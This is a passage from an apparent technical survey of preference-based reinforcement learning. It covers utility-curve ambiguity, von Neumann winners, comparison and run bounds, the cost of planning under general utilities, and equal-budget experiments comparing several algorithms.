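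The learner must also know the curve that relates utility gaps to preference rates. Suppose people prefer a smooth handover to an awkward one 70% of the time, an awkward one to a drop 80%, and a smooth one to a drop 90.3%. A logistic curve fits these rates with utility gaps of 0.85 and 1.39. A curve made of straight segments fits them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of a smooth handover and a 39% chance of a drop is worse than a guaranteed awkward handover under the first curve but better under the second, so even unlimited comparisons of single handovers can't determine which option is better. The published example swaps the two probabilities, which makes the guaranteed outcome better under both curves.

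### General preferences as a game

If no utility fits the expert's preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner by solving the policy game, in which each player acts in its own copy of the environment.

The game is easier when only the final state matters, as when someone judges a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks afterwards. Each player then receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and can use a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. When preferences depend on the whole run, Wang and colleagues still bound the number of runs and comparisons, but they do not show that the computation is efficient.

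The table compares these rates for problems with small numbers of states and actions.

| What the learner finds | Main assumption | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the highest expected reward (Xu and colleagues) | win margins follow hidden rewards | H²SA/ε² |
| Policy with the highest expected utility (Wang and colleagues) | known curve with slope at least α | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| von Neumann winner (Wang and colleagues) | only final states matter | H³S²A/ε² |

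The last rate does not contain α, because a von Neumann winner depends on the preference rates themselves and the learner never converts them into utility gaps. The rows use different scales, so the table does not show which method is most efficient. Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that the best expected total is at most 1, while Wang and colleagues allow totals up to H. In the last row, ε measures a difference in win probability.

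### Feedback about whole runs

Chen and colleagues study how much it costs a learner to see only a run's total reward instead of a reward for each step. Their bound depends on *coverability*, which measures how differently the available policies behave. In a one-step task with three actions, coverability is 3, because a policy can choose an action at most three times as often as an even mixture would. If C is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the functions the learner has to fit, their algorithm needs on the order of

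C · d · H³ / ε²

runs. They prove that comparisons generated by a Bradley–Terry model allow equivalent efficiency.

In other problems, learning without step rewards takes far more runs. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the learner knows how the environment behaves and the reward depends on d unknown weights. About d²/ε² runs are enough if the learner sees a reward after each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. A learner that sees only comparisons of whole runs also doesn't see the rewards for individual steps.

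More answers also cannot remove every kind of error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers K runs with M answers about each and proves that regret can be at least on the order of the larger of √(dHK/M) and ω, where ω is the total amount by which the sources' preferences differ from the true ones. Asking 100 people instead of one divides the first term by ten but leaves ω unchanged.

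These worst-case bounds may overstate how many comparisons an easy problem needs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound that depends on which pairs the learner can query and on the true preferences between them.

### Planning backwards through time

A learner that has an objective must still find the best policy. With a Markov reward, it can start at the last step and work backwards. A task with ten states, four actions and 20 steps has 800 combinations of step, state and action. For each combination, the learner averages over ten possible next states, so about 8,000 multiplications are enough.

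The same task allows up to about 10³² trajectories, and a general utility may give each one an unrelated value. Drago and colleagues therefore describe planning as efficient with Markov rewards but intractable with general utilities. So giving each trajectory a number is not enough to make planning easy.

Some utilities need only a little memory. If the robot has to remember which side it approached from, the number of states doubles, and the computation doubles to about 16,000 multiplications. Remembering ten such facts takes about 8 million multiplications.

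Relations on policies usually have the same problem as general utilities. The backward construction by Colaço Carr and colleagues needs no reward, but it may have to compare gambles at every possible history, and comparisons by win probability can violate the consistency it requires. However, if the opponent is fixed and the expert judges only final states, the learner can treat the chance of winning as a reward at the last step and plan backwards.

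Incomparability also makes it harder to fit a model to the expert's answers. Drago and colleagues (2026) show that when the expert has four possible answers, including "incomparable", every model that meets their conditions can have local optima, so the fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Learners that cannot plan backwards often adjust a policy's parameters and run it again. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such direct searches were simple but inefficient, and typically handled fewer than 100 parameters. Methods based on value functions use the order of the steps to reduce the number of runs, but errors in the estimated values can make them unstable. This difference matters less when a language model's whole response counts as one action, because there are no later steps to plan for.

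### Tests with equal budgets

Xu and colleagues compared their direct method with dueling posterior sampling, which learns a utility, and with EPMC, a relative of preference-based policy iteration that learns preferences between actions. They gave each method the same number of runs, between two and eight for every non-final state, and repeated each test 32 times.

In one task, an agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid by moving right or down and collecting rewards. The direct method did best overall. When comparisons were nearly noise-free, it almost always found the best route. With noisier comparisons, the results of all three methods varied widely. In the other task, a set of randomly generated problems with 20 states and five steps, the direct method outperformed both other methods by more than two standard deviations.

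Xu and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Their method deliberately visits each state it can reach, whereas the other two explored almost at random because their estimates of action values were still poor. They also point out that the other two methods aim to earn reward while learning, rather than to find the best final policy within a fixed budget. The grid also favours direct comparison because its moves have predictable effects, so comparing two policies is the same as comparing two runs.

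Novoseller and colleagues ran their dueling posterior sampling algorithm 100 times on each of three kinds of task. It clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. In one task, where a small reward was easy to find and a larger one was harder to reach, most versions of dueling posterior sampling learned better from slightly noisy comparisons than from nearly perfect ones.

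In all these tests, hidden rewards generated the preferences, so there was a utility for the value-based method to learn. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated-robot experiments where preferences also came from an ordinary reward, self-play learned at least as efficiently as the reward model. Learning a utility therefore does not guarantee that a method needs less feedback, even when the utility exists.
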